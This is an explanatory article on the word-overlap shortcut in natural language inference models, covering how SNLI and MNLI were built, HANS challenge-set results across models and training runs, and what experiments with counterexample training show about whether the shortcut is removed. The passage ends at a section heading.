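# Removing the word-overlap shortcut from natural language inference models by training on counterexamples

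## Natural language inference, the word-overlap shortcut, and what removing it could mean

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A model chooses among three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither. Older papers call this task recognizing textual entailment. Researchers use it to measure language understanding because the correct label can depend on word meaning, grammar, negation, tense or knowledge of the world.

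Models trained for natural language inference often rely on word overlap, answering "entailment" when all or most of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. This is usually right in ordinary data, but it fails on a pair such as "The lawyer saw the actor" and "The actor saw the lawyer", where the words match but the first sentence does not entail the second. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data without determining the correct answer, is called a shortcut. The most direct remedy is counterexample training, in which developers add training pairs whose words match but whose correct label is "not entailment". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tried this on four models. The models then generally did very well on HANS, a test the researchers had built to expose the shortcut. It is less clear whether such models have stopped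 relying on word overlap or still rely on it in ways that tests like HANS don't detect.

### How crowd workers wrote the data

Most of this research relies on two datasets, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) and the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe how they built SNLI in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a photograph's caption, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The instructions gave an example of each for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

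- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The two sentences contradict each other only under the convention that they describe the same scene, since some other pets could be sitting on a couch while the dogs run. Photo captions make that assumption natural, which is partly why Bowman and colleagues used them. About 2,500 workers contributed to the corpus of 570,152 pairs. About a tenth of the pairs went through a further round of labelling. At least three of five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed for only 58%.

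Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres of English, including government reports, travel guides, telephone conversations and fiction. The resulting dataset, MNLI, has about 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training.

Both procedures asked people to write sentences to order, and people who do that fall into habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly and about 53% of MNLI, compared with roughly 35% for always guessing the most common label. The word "outdoors" was associated with entailment, for instance, and "nobody" with contradiction. The workers' instructions may have encouraged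 some of these habits, since the sample entailment in them contains both "animals" and "outdoors". *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that hypothesis-only models clearly beat guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets.

Language models given the same instructions do not write cleaner data. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) had GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral recreate part of SNLI. Hypothesis-only classifiers reached 86 to 96% accuracy on the resulting data. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its contradictions. Researchers are still working on hypothesis-only cues, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

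### Word overlap

Word overlap depends on both the premise and the hypothesis, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis cannot detect it. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) defines it as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise, |h ∩ p| / |h|. Even an overlap of 1 or 0 does not determine the label. "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" does not entail "The young man is giving the old man a hug", although every word of the hypothesis, including "man", occurs in the premise and the overlap is therefore 1. "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside" with an overlap of 0.

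In the training data, though, word overlap and entailment are correlated. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. Since the three labels are about equally common, roughly 96% of the hypotheses that use only premise words are entailments, probably because deleting words from a caption is a quick way to write something true.

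The pattern is weaker when overlap falls short of full containment. In *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019) ranked SNLI pairs by the proportion of words the two sentences share. Among the top 1,000 pairs, 50.8% were entailments, 40.7% neutral and 8.5% contradictions. High overlap on this looser measure is better evidence against contradiction than for entailment.

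New datasets have the same problem. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tests a rule that assigns entailment to the pairs with the highest word overlap, contradiction to those in the middle and neutral to those with the lowest. The rule's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 56.95% on the unfiltered data. Filtering lowered it only to 54.09% on the normal version, but to 39.66% on the hard version.

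### Three heuristics and their support in MNLI

McCoy and colleagues split the overlap shortcut into three rules that a model might follow. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails every hypothesis made from its words, in any order. Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails every unbroken run of its words. Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails every complete phrase or clause in its parse tree, the diagram of its grammatical parts. They also counted the MNLI training pairs that support and contradict each rule.

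| Heuristic | A pair where it works | A pair where it fails | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." / "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The lawyer saw the actor." / "The actor saw the lawyer." | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." / "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The senator near the lawyer danced." / "The lawyer danced." | 1,274 | 72 |
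| Constituent | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran." / "The actor slept." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." / "The actor slept." | 1,004 | 58 |

The counts are nested, since every constituent case is also a subsequence case and every subsequence case is also a lexical overlap case. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves 884 pairs that support the shortcut and 189 that contradict it, all with a hypothesis that is not simply a run of words from the premise. The evidence for the shortcut is therefore weakest for pairs like the one about the lawyer and the actor, at under five to one, compared with almost eighteen to one for subsequences.

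A model may learn little even from the 261 contradicting pairs. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right by learning a second rule about negation while keeping the overlap rule for everything else. That leaves 128 pairs without this cue, about one in 3,000 training examples. One of them has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

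These figures depend on how one matches words. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports 727 MNLI training pairs with high overlap and a non-entailment label. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) built a balanced set of 18,542 MNLI training pairs. Half of these, or about 9,271, have full overlap, which is nearly four times the total that McCoy and colleagues found. Still, on either count of counterexamples, such pairs make up less than 0.2% of the training data.

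A model trained on such data learns to associate word overlap with entailment. Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, on MNLI and tested it on SNLI pairs sorted by overlap. At full overlap, it got 99.7% of the entailed pairs right but only 13.3% of the non-entailed ones. With overlap between 0.8 and 1, the two figures were 92.9% and 83.0%, so the strong bias towards entailment appeared only when every word matched. At overlap below 0.2, the bias reversed, and BERT got 96.7% of the non-entailed pairs right but only 55.5% of the entailed ones. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models, after ordinary training on the task, also often give low confidence to the correct answer when the words match but the first sentence doesn't entail the second.

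### Fine-tuning, encoders, heads and probes

NLI models usually start as general language models trained on large amounts of text. Fine-tuning trains them further on labelled sentence pairs, adjusting their weights to reduce errors on the labels. Models seem to learn the overlap shortcut during fine-tuning. Rajaee and colleagues tested BERT before fine-tuning by having it fill in a blank between premise and hypothesis. They found no lean towards either label, but a few training examples were enough to produce one.

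A fine-tuned model has an encoder, which turns the sentence pair into a vector z (a list of numbers), and a classifier head, which turns z into a label. Mendelson and Belinkov write the model as f(x) = F(R(x)), where R is the encoder and F is the head. The head is often a single layer that computes softmax(Uz + c). Each label gets a weighted sum of the numbers in z, and the softmax function converts the three sums into probabilities. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses this arrangement with the language model Llama-2-7B, whose head takes the vector of the last token (a word or piece of a word) in the input.

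A probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen encoder's vectors to predict some property other than the NLI label. Mendelson and Belinkov's overlap probe, for example, predicts whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If a probe succeeds on new pairs, the property is decodable, meaning that the probe can extract it from the vectors. The head may or may not use that property.

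### Three meanings of "removed"

A claim that training has removed the shortcut could mean three different things. The earlier example of the lawyer and the actor can illustrate them, using a model that used to answer "entailment".

The first is a behavioural fix, meaning that the model now labels this pair and others like it "non-entailment". Challenge sets are test sets built so that a model relying on the shortcut fails part of them. They can show that the behaviour is fixed for the kinds of pair they contain.

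In a representational fix, the encoder's output vector for this pair no longer encodes that all the words match, and a probe trained on many such vectors cannot recover this information.

The third claim is that the model no longer uses overlap. A model uses overlap if changing the overlap, while keeping the correct label the same, causes its answer to change. To test this, one could replace "lawyer" in the hypothesis with "judge". "The actor saw the judge" still does not follow from the premise, but it now contains a word that the premise lacks. If the model outputs "entailment" for the original and "non-entailment" for the altered version, overlap probably made the difference. This is not certain because swapping a word changes other things too, which is one reason for researchers to edit the vector directly instead.

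Some of these claims can be true of a model while others are false. Suppose a model's encoder outputs just two numbers. The first, o, is 1 if all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise and 0 otherwise. The second, m, is 1 if the two sentences agree on who did what to whom. The premise is always "The lawyer saw the actor", and each of the three rows is a possible head.

| The head answers "entailment" when | "The actor saw the lawyer" (o = 1, m = 0) | "The lawyer saw the actor" (o = 1, m = 1) | "The attorney saw the performer" (o = 0, m = 1) |
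|---|---|---|---|
| o > 0.5 | entailment (wrong) | entailment | non-entailment (wrong) |
| m > 0.5 | non-entailment | entailment | entailment |
| o + m > 1.5 | non-entailment | entailment | non-entailment (wrong) |

Replacing the head in the top row with the one in the middle row corrects every answer. This fixes the model's behaviour but not its representation, because the encoder is unchanged and a probe can still read o perfectly.

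The bottom row is a bigger problem for anyone relying on challenge sets. This head is right whenever all the words match, so it would get a perfect score on HANS, where the words match in both halves. But it still uses overlap. Between the last two columns, o drops from 1 to 0 and the head's answer flips, even though the correct label stays at "entailment". The lawyer-and-actor pair could not have shown this, because with m = 0 this head outputs "non-entailment" whatever the overlap. Something similar may happen in real models. Rajaee and colleagues tried three methods for reducing the shortcut, none of which added new counterexamples. All three improved BERT's answers on non-entailed pairs with full overlap, but none fixed its errors on entailed pairs with little overlap.

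Some methods do change only the head. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, worked mainly with image classifiers. They trained one network on pictures in which the background always matched the type of bird, with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. It scored 38.4% on the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately. The same network scored 94% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, so it had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight. In such cases, retraining the last layer on a small balanced set greatly improved the results without changing the vectors that layer receives. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and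 found that it can raise accuracy on the worst group but that the models remain susceptible to the shortcut, so even the change in behaviour may be partial.

Counterexample training normally updates the encoder as well as the head, so these results show what is possible but don't establish what happens in NLI. Mendelson and Belinkov provide closer evidence from NLI models trained with model-based debiasing, which adds no data but gives less weight to training examples that a weak, shortcut-driven model already gets right. Their models improved on HANS, but overlap also became easier to read from the vectors.

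It is also doubtful that a representational fix is desirable. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish a feature's probability of necessity, the chance that the label would change if the feature changed, from its probability of sufficiency, the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. Word overlap has a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. As an example of necessity, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The teacher paid the doctor". Joshi and colleagues conclude that even an ideal reader must rely on such features, and they found that deleting them from a model's vectors significantly hurt its performance.

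Their argument depends on replacing words more or less at random, since replacing a word with a synonym would not change the label. A good model probably needs a record of which words correspond, rather than a count of them. But a probe could compute the count from that record, so being able to decode overlap is not in itself a sign of failure. Testing whether the model uses overlap, as defined above, is fairer because the correct label stays fixed, so any change in the model's answer is a mistake.

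### Two kinds of adversarial training

The term "adversarial training" covers two different procedures in this literature. In one, developers add hard examples to the training data. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a version in which a second model generates examples that fool the first, and the first model then trains on them. People can also write the examples, as they did for the roughly 163,000 training pairs of *Adversarial NLI* (2019).

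The other procedure trains the encoder to remove the cues. In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) attached a second classifier that tried to predict the NLI label from the hypothesis's vector alone. During training they reversed the sign of the correction that this classifier sent back to the encoder, so that each step made the encoder's vectors less useful for that prediction. The second classifier performed badly, as intended. But when the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on the same vectors, it did nearly as well as a model trained from the start on hypotheses alone, so the vectors still contained the cues. Even with vectors from a random, untrained encoder, a classifier reached 63.26% accuracy, against 34.28% for guessing the most common label, perhaps because the word vectors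 fed into the encoder already held much of the information.

Counterexample training is adversarial only in that it adds hard examples. It rewards correct labels but does not directly penalise an encoder for encoding information about word overlap.

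## Challenge-set scores of models trained without counterexamples

HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, is the main challenge set for the overlap shortcut. All 30,000 of its pairs have full word overlap, and half are labeled "entailment" and half "non-entailment". The score of a model trained without counterexamples is the baseline for judging whether counterexamples fixed it. This baseline varies widely, from about 50% to 69% overall for the base version of BERT alone.

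### How HANS works

McCoy and colleagues generated HANS by filling the slots in 30 templates, with 1,000 pairs from each. One template has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", which gives pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". The lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent heuristics have ten templates each, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Although the heuristics are nested, their test pairs are separate. For instance, the hypothesis in a lexical overlap pair is never an unbroken run of words from the premise.

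The vocabulary is small, and most of its nouns refer to people, such as lawyers, doctors and actors, who can all plausibly see, help or advise one another. McCoy and colleagues chose these nouns deliberately, since a model could reject "The book read the student" simply because books don't read, without using word order. They also restricted the verbs to ones that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in each construction the templates need, so that a model would not fail just because it had never seen "believed" followed by a clause.

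HANS has two labels where MNLI has three, because contradiction and neutral are often hard to tell apart in its sentence pairs. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge. Researchers take the model's highest-scoring label and count both "contradiction" and "neutral" as "non-entailment". Adding the two probabilities together instead made little difference for the 2019 models, which almost always gave more than half of the probability to a single label. *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) points out that, with this conversion, a model that picks among the three labels at random favours "non-entailment". It would score about 33% on the entailment half of HANS and 67% on the other half.

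An overall score can hide complete reliance on the shortcut. A model that always answers "entailment" gets 100% on one half and 0% on the other, for an overall score of 50%, the same as flipping a coin. Papers that give only the overall accuracy sometimes also give the share of pairs that the model labelled "entailment", and from these two numbers one can work out both halves:

- accuracy on the entailment half = overall accuracy + share of "entailment" answers − 0.5
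- accuracy on the non-entailment half = overall accuracy − share of "entailment" answers + 0.5

### Scores from 2019 to 2026

The BERT model that McCoy and colleagues tested in 2019 scored 84% on MNLI's test set. On HANS, it got at least 95% of the entailed pairs right for each heuristic. On the non-entailed pairs, it got 16% right for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequence and 16% for constituent. Three older models mostly scored close to zero on these pairs. BERT's few successes came from particular templates. It was right 39% of the time on pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", but never when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object.

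People find parts of HANS hard too. After excluding 105 crowd workers who got control questions wrong, McCoy and colleagues found that the remaining 95 averaged 76% accuracy. Three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so they were probably not relying on word overlap.

Researchers still fine-tune BERT on MNLI as a baseline. Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, averaged five runs each of BERT, the smaller DistilBERT, and RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, averaged ten runs of BERT, which scored 52% overall and answered "entailment" 94.7% of the time. By the formulas above, it scored about 97% on the entailment half and 7% on the non-entailment half. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning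 Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two much larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on a small subset of MNLI.

| Model | Source | Date | Entailment half | Non-entailment half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | McCoy and colleagues | 2019 | 97% | 12% |
| BERT | Min and colleagues | June 2025 | 97% | 7% |
| DistilBERT | Delbari and Pilehvar | July 2025 | 97.3% | 9.6% |
| BERT | Delbari and Pilehvar | July 2025 | 97.7% | 32.4% |
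| RoBERTa | Delbari and Pilehvar | July 2025 | 98.7% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gao and colleagues | September 2026 | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Gao and colleagues | September 2026 | 99.2% | 45.1% |

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) reported overall scores of 52.4% for BERT and 74.5% for RoBERTa, averaged over three runs. The RoBERTa score is almost the same as Delbari and Pilehvar's 74.4%, but the BERT score is much lower than their 65%. Training settings may explain the BERT gap. Both teams allowed BERT up to five passes through the data, but Delbari and Pilehvar updated the model's weights after every 32 pairs, or about 61,000 times in all, while Ravuru and Srivastava updated them after every 1,024 pairs, or fewer than 2,000 times.

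Llama and Qwen have more than 60 times as many parameters (adjustable weights) as BERT and scored at least 92% on MNLI, yet they mislabelled more than half of the non-entailed pairs in HANS. This may be partly because they trained on so little of MNLI, and so saw even fewer of its natural counterexamples. Gao and colleagues also tried adding written descriptions of a good and a misleading approach to the training, without adding counterexamples. This raised the non-entailment scores only to 47.5% for Llama and 50.3% for Qwen.

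Large models can also do the task from a prompt, without fine-tuning. In June 2025, Min and colleagues reported that GPT-4o got 82% of HANS right overall, whether or not the prompt included five worked examples. They cite a 2024 result of 75% for the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4o's score is better than the crowd workers' and well below the linguists', but a model could get 82% overall by scoring 100% on one half of HANS and 64% on the other. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so its score is a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

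*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, June 2026) compared models' internal vectors for a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shares many of its words but means something else. A model passes if the vectors for the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor's. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 made errors at every depth of the network, though fewer in the later layers. Models trained specifically to measure similarity of meaning were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a name, but struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. The test measures similarity rather than entailment, so a model might fail it but still label HANS pairs correctly.

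### Differences between training runs

BERT models with the same architecture, pretrained weights and training set can still get very different scores on HANS. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the initial weights of the classifier head and the order of the training examples. On MNLI's development set, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs on average.

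On HANS, the results were fairly stable in five of the six categories. In the sixth, non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. The table shows the five templates in that category.

| Premise and hypothesis | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist." / "The artist mentioned the senators." | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors." / "The doctors saw the manager." | 4% | 41% | 76% |
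| "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw." / "The banker called the tourists." | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists." / "The presidents saw the tourists." | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers." / "The senators helped the managers." | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Some of these models had partly learned to use word order while others had hardly learned it at all, and their MNLI scores did not show which were which. According to McCoy, Min and Linzen, the likely reason is that many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, so which one a model reaches depends on chance. A later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this explanation by reporting that the runs with good scores on these pairs and the runs with bad scores lie in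 separate basins. A basin is a region of weight settings with low error, and a direct path from one basin to another passes through settings with higher error.

Scores on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across the 100 runs, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 17 points (12 × √2). An experiment that tests a remedy by comparing one ordinary model with one treated model could easily show a gain of that size by chance.

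Scores also depend on the software and settings. Bhargava and colleagues found that published overall scores for ordinary BERT-base ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%. In their own runs, the same model averaged 54% with a standard training program and 69% with one they wrote themselves.

### Model size and longer training

Larger models and longer training both tend to improve scores on HANS. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, tested this on the lexical overlap part of HANS. They fine-tuned each model six times on MNLI and took the median results after one pass through the data and after six passes.

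| Model | Entailed pairs, one pass | Non-entailed pairs, one pass | Entailed pairs, six passes | Non-entailed pairs, six passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 97.3% | 3.6% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT-large | 91.1% | 27.6% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.4% | 9.7% | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.8% | 81.4% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

RoBERTa-large nearly solved this part of HANS without added counterexamples. Its accuracy on MNLI's development set rose only from 87.8% to 89.3% between the first and sixth training passes, so someone tracking only that accuracy might have stopped training too early.

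Size seems to help only above a certain point. In Bhargava and colleagues' experiments with their own program, versions of BERT with 4 to 42 million parameters all scored between 50% and 52% on HANS overall. BERT-base, with 110 million, scored 69%, and BERT-large, with 340 million, scored 78%. Other factors matter too, since ALBERT-base, which reuses the same weights in every layer, also scored 69% with only 11 million parameters.

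MNLI contains a few natural counterexamples, and these probably account for much of the improvement. Bhargava and colleagues cite Tu and colleagues, who found that models take longer to learn such pairs and that longer training doesn't help if the pairs are removed. Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning from rare examples. They compared how well models predict text before any fine-tuning. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa did 4% and 8% better than the base versions on ordinary sentences, but 15% and 33% better on improbable ones. This evidence is indirect, since predicting unusual sentences is a different task from learning from unusual training pairs.

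If this explanation is right, models described as "trained without counterexamples" actually saw very few, and counterexample training strengthens a signal that large models can already pick up. A method that improves BERT-base might then add little to a larger model.

### The threshold objection

A model can improve on the non-entailment half without getting better at telling the two halves apart. If it answers "entailment" whenever the entailment score it gives a pair is above some threshold, raising the threshold changes some "entailment" answers to "non-entailment". This can only raise accuracy on the non-entailment half and lower it on the entailment half.

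Something like this happened to BERT-base in the table above. Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by subtracting accuracy on non-entailed pairs from accuracy on entailed ones. With longer training, this gap shrank from 93.7 points to 18.5 for BERT-base, the largest reduction of the four models. But the average of the two accuracies rose only from 50.5% to 52.8%, so BERT-base had mostly become less likely to answer "entailment". For RoBERTa-base, the average rose from 54.6% to 87.4%, which a change of threshold alone is unlikely to explain.

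In a more extreme example, Min and colleagues gave BERT an extra input during fine-tuning and testing, a graph of each sentence's meaning written out as text. The resulting models answered "non-entailment" for 86.6% of HANS and scored 47% overall. By the formulas above, their accuracy on the non-entailment half was about 84%, compared with 7% for ordinary BERT. Their accuracy on the entailment half was about 10%, compared with 97% for ordinary BERT. If a paper reported only the non-entailment half, this result could look like a large improvement.

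Even a better overall score on HANS can come from a model answering "no" more often in general. When Min and colleagues added the same kind of graph to GPT-4o's prompt, its HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The model gave more negative answers on both datasets. The researchers concluded that the graphs exaggerated superficial differences between the sentences, which helps on HANS.

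A badly placed threshold can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model gave every entailed pair in HANS a score of 0.9 and every non-entailed pair 0.7, it would separate them perfectly, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would get the non-entailed half wrong. Delbari and Pilehvar argue that many failures on HANS are of this sort, because the encoder's vectors still separate the two classes. One solution is to report how often an entailed pair scores higher than a non-entailed one, which does not depend on the threshold.

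### Other limits of a HANS score

The 30,000 pairs in HANS are not independent tests, because they come from only 30 templates and a small vocabulary. Models often get nearly all or nearly none of a template's pairs right. All 100 of the BERT models described above got at least 99% of the entailed passives right and at most 4% of the non-entailed ones. A model could therefore gain several points by learning to answer one sentence pattern. Even a model with a perfect score could still be using overlap, as the earlier example of a head that adds o and m showed.

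A wrong answer also does not prove that overlap caused it. The model may have misread a sentence that is hard to parse, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", which does not entail "The actors presented the doctors". McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people who read a similar sentence, "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", later said that Jerry had played the violin. Misreading is a less convincing explanation for errors on simple swaps of subject and object. BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require it to identify the subject, so it probably has the grammatical information but has not learned to use it for inference.

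Another possibility is that models lean towards "entailment" whenever they are unsure. Bhargava and colleagues took MNLI training pairs on which BERT had low confidence and inserted random characters into 30% of the content words, so that fewer words matched. If only overlap produced "entailment" answers, these should have become rarer. Instead, BERT's accuracy rose by 18 points on entailed pairs and fell by 29 on contradictions. RoBERTa's rose by 12 points and fell by 8. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the damaged pairs still share some words and that the models rely on these when they can't find subtler cues. The result shows that models can answer "entailment" more often when fewer words match, but it doesn't rule out the overlap shortcut.

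### The Stress Test and PAWS

The word overlap section of the Stress Test, which Naik and colleagues published in 2018, lowers the overlap between premise and hypothesis by adding "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis in ordinary MNLI pairs. The overlap falls because the premise usually lacks some of the added words, but the correct label stays the same. In Delbari and Pilehvar's 2025 runs, BERT's accuracy fell from 84.3% on unmodified MNLI to 59.0% on these pairs, and RoBERTa's fell from 87.5% to 63.0%.

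The odd phrase alone does not explain the drop, because BERT still scored 82.3% in another section of the Stress Test, where the same phrase appears five times at the end of the premise. Extra words therefore lower the score much more in the hypothesis, where they reduce the overlap, than in the premise. This comes closer than HANS to testing whether a model uses overlap. In the hypothesis, however, the phrase also adds a claim that is not in the premise, and a model might answer "neutral" for that reason.

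PAWS, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, tests a related task, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. The sentences in each pair share most of their words, as in "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" In 2022, Bandel and colleagues trained models on ordinary pairs of questions from the website Quora and tested them on PAWS. After six passes through the training data, RoBERTa-large correctly classified 94.8% of the paraphrases but only 23.9% of the non-paraphrases. The same pre-trained model, fine-tuned on MNLI, had correctly classified 92.4% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS. Its success on HANS evidently depended on the fine-tuning data or the task as well as on its size.

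## Training experiments with template-made counterexamples and rebalanced data

Counterexample training usually raises accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS. The model may have improved because it learned a general rule about who did what to whom, memorised some sentence patterns, or became less likely to answer "entailment" to any pair. Researchers can partly distinguish these explanations by testing sentence types that the added data lacked and by checking whether accuracy on entailed pairs fell.

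### Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs

McCoy and colleagues used the HANS templates to generate 30,000 pairs that did not appear in HANS itself. They added these to MNLI's training data and retrained their four models. BERT then scored 100% in all six categories of HANS. Its accuracy on MNLI's test set hardly changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%.

A perfect score on familiar templates is weak evidence that a model has learned a general rule. Decomposable Attention, one of the other three models, compares the words of the two sentences without access to their order. After the same training, it got only 26% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right, because it cannot tell "The lawyer saw the actor" from "The actor saw the lawyer". But it got 96% of the entailed and 100% of the non-entailed constituent pairs right. Those templates use different words for the two labels, such as "because" and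 "certainly" in entailed pairs and "unless" and "probably" in non-entailed ones, and BERT may have learned the same cues.

HANS is also unusually easy to learn. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues fine-tuned several models on pairs from HANS, and all quickly reached 100% accuracy. When fine-tuned on up to 11,990 pairs from PAWS, the paraphrase test, the models improved slowly and reached only about 90%. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar.

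### Leaving out some sentence types

To check whether the models had only memorised templates, McCoy and colleagues left six of the 30 sentence types out of the added data and tested the models on those six. They did this five times, leaving out each type once. BERT's accuracy on the left-out non-entailed types averaged 56%, up from 12% without any added data. On the left-out entailed types it averaged 73%, down from 97%. The average of the two rose only from about 55% to 64%, far below the 100% that BERT scored when trained on every type.

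For six constructions, the researchers left both the entailed and the non-entailed versions out of the added data together. These cases are the most informative because the added data did not directly show BERT how to label them. Before the training, BERT labeled nearly all of the entailed versions correctly.

| Construction left out | Non-entailed pairs, MNLI only | Non-entailed pairs, with added data | Entailed pairs, with added data |
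|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, as in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" | 25% | 97% | 100% |
| Relative clauses, as in "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" | 18% | 84% | 100% |
| Adverbs, such as "probably" and "certainly" | 8% | 84% | 96% |
| Clauses after verbs such as "said" and "remembered" | 22% | 98% | 43% |
| Clauses after words such as "unless" and "because" | 50% | 100% | 3% |
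| Main clauses that accompany an "unless" or "although" clause | 0% | 17% | 97% |

In the first three rows, BERT separated the two versions well, which neither a memorised template nor a general bias against answering "entailment" would explain. In the last two rows, it gave nearly every pair the same answer. It did not distinguish "Because the banker ran", which entails that the banker ran, from "Unless the banker ran", which does not.

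Training on counterexamples can teach a model a new shortcut. In one of the five experiments, the added data included passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" paired with "The senators helped the managers", but none that did. BERT's accuracy on passive premises that did entail their hypotheses fell from 100% to 0%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive.

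### Transfer to comparisons

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on a separate set of sentence pairs, made by Dasgupta and colleagues, that uses comparisons. For example, if a cat is not nastier than a dog, it does not follow that the dog is not nastier than the cat. HANS contains no comparisons, and the two sets use different vocabulary.

After training on the HANS-like pairs, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on the short non-entailed comparisons, but only from 26% to 33% on the long ones. It got all the entailed comparisons right before and after training. The gain on short sentences is good evidence that BERT learned something beyond the HANS templates, although a better threshold for predicting entailment could produce the same gain if BERT already scored the entailed pairs higher. The researchers suspect that the long sentences improved less because most HANS sentences are short.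 If so, what BERT learned about word order depended on sentence length, which has nothing to do with entailment.

### Swapping subjects and objects in MNLI sentences

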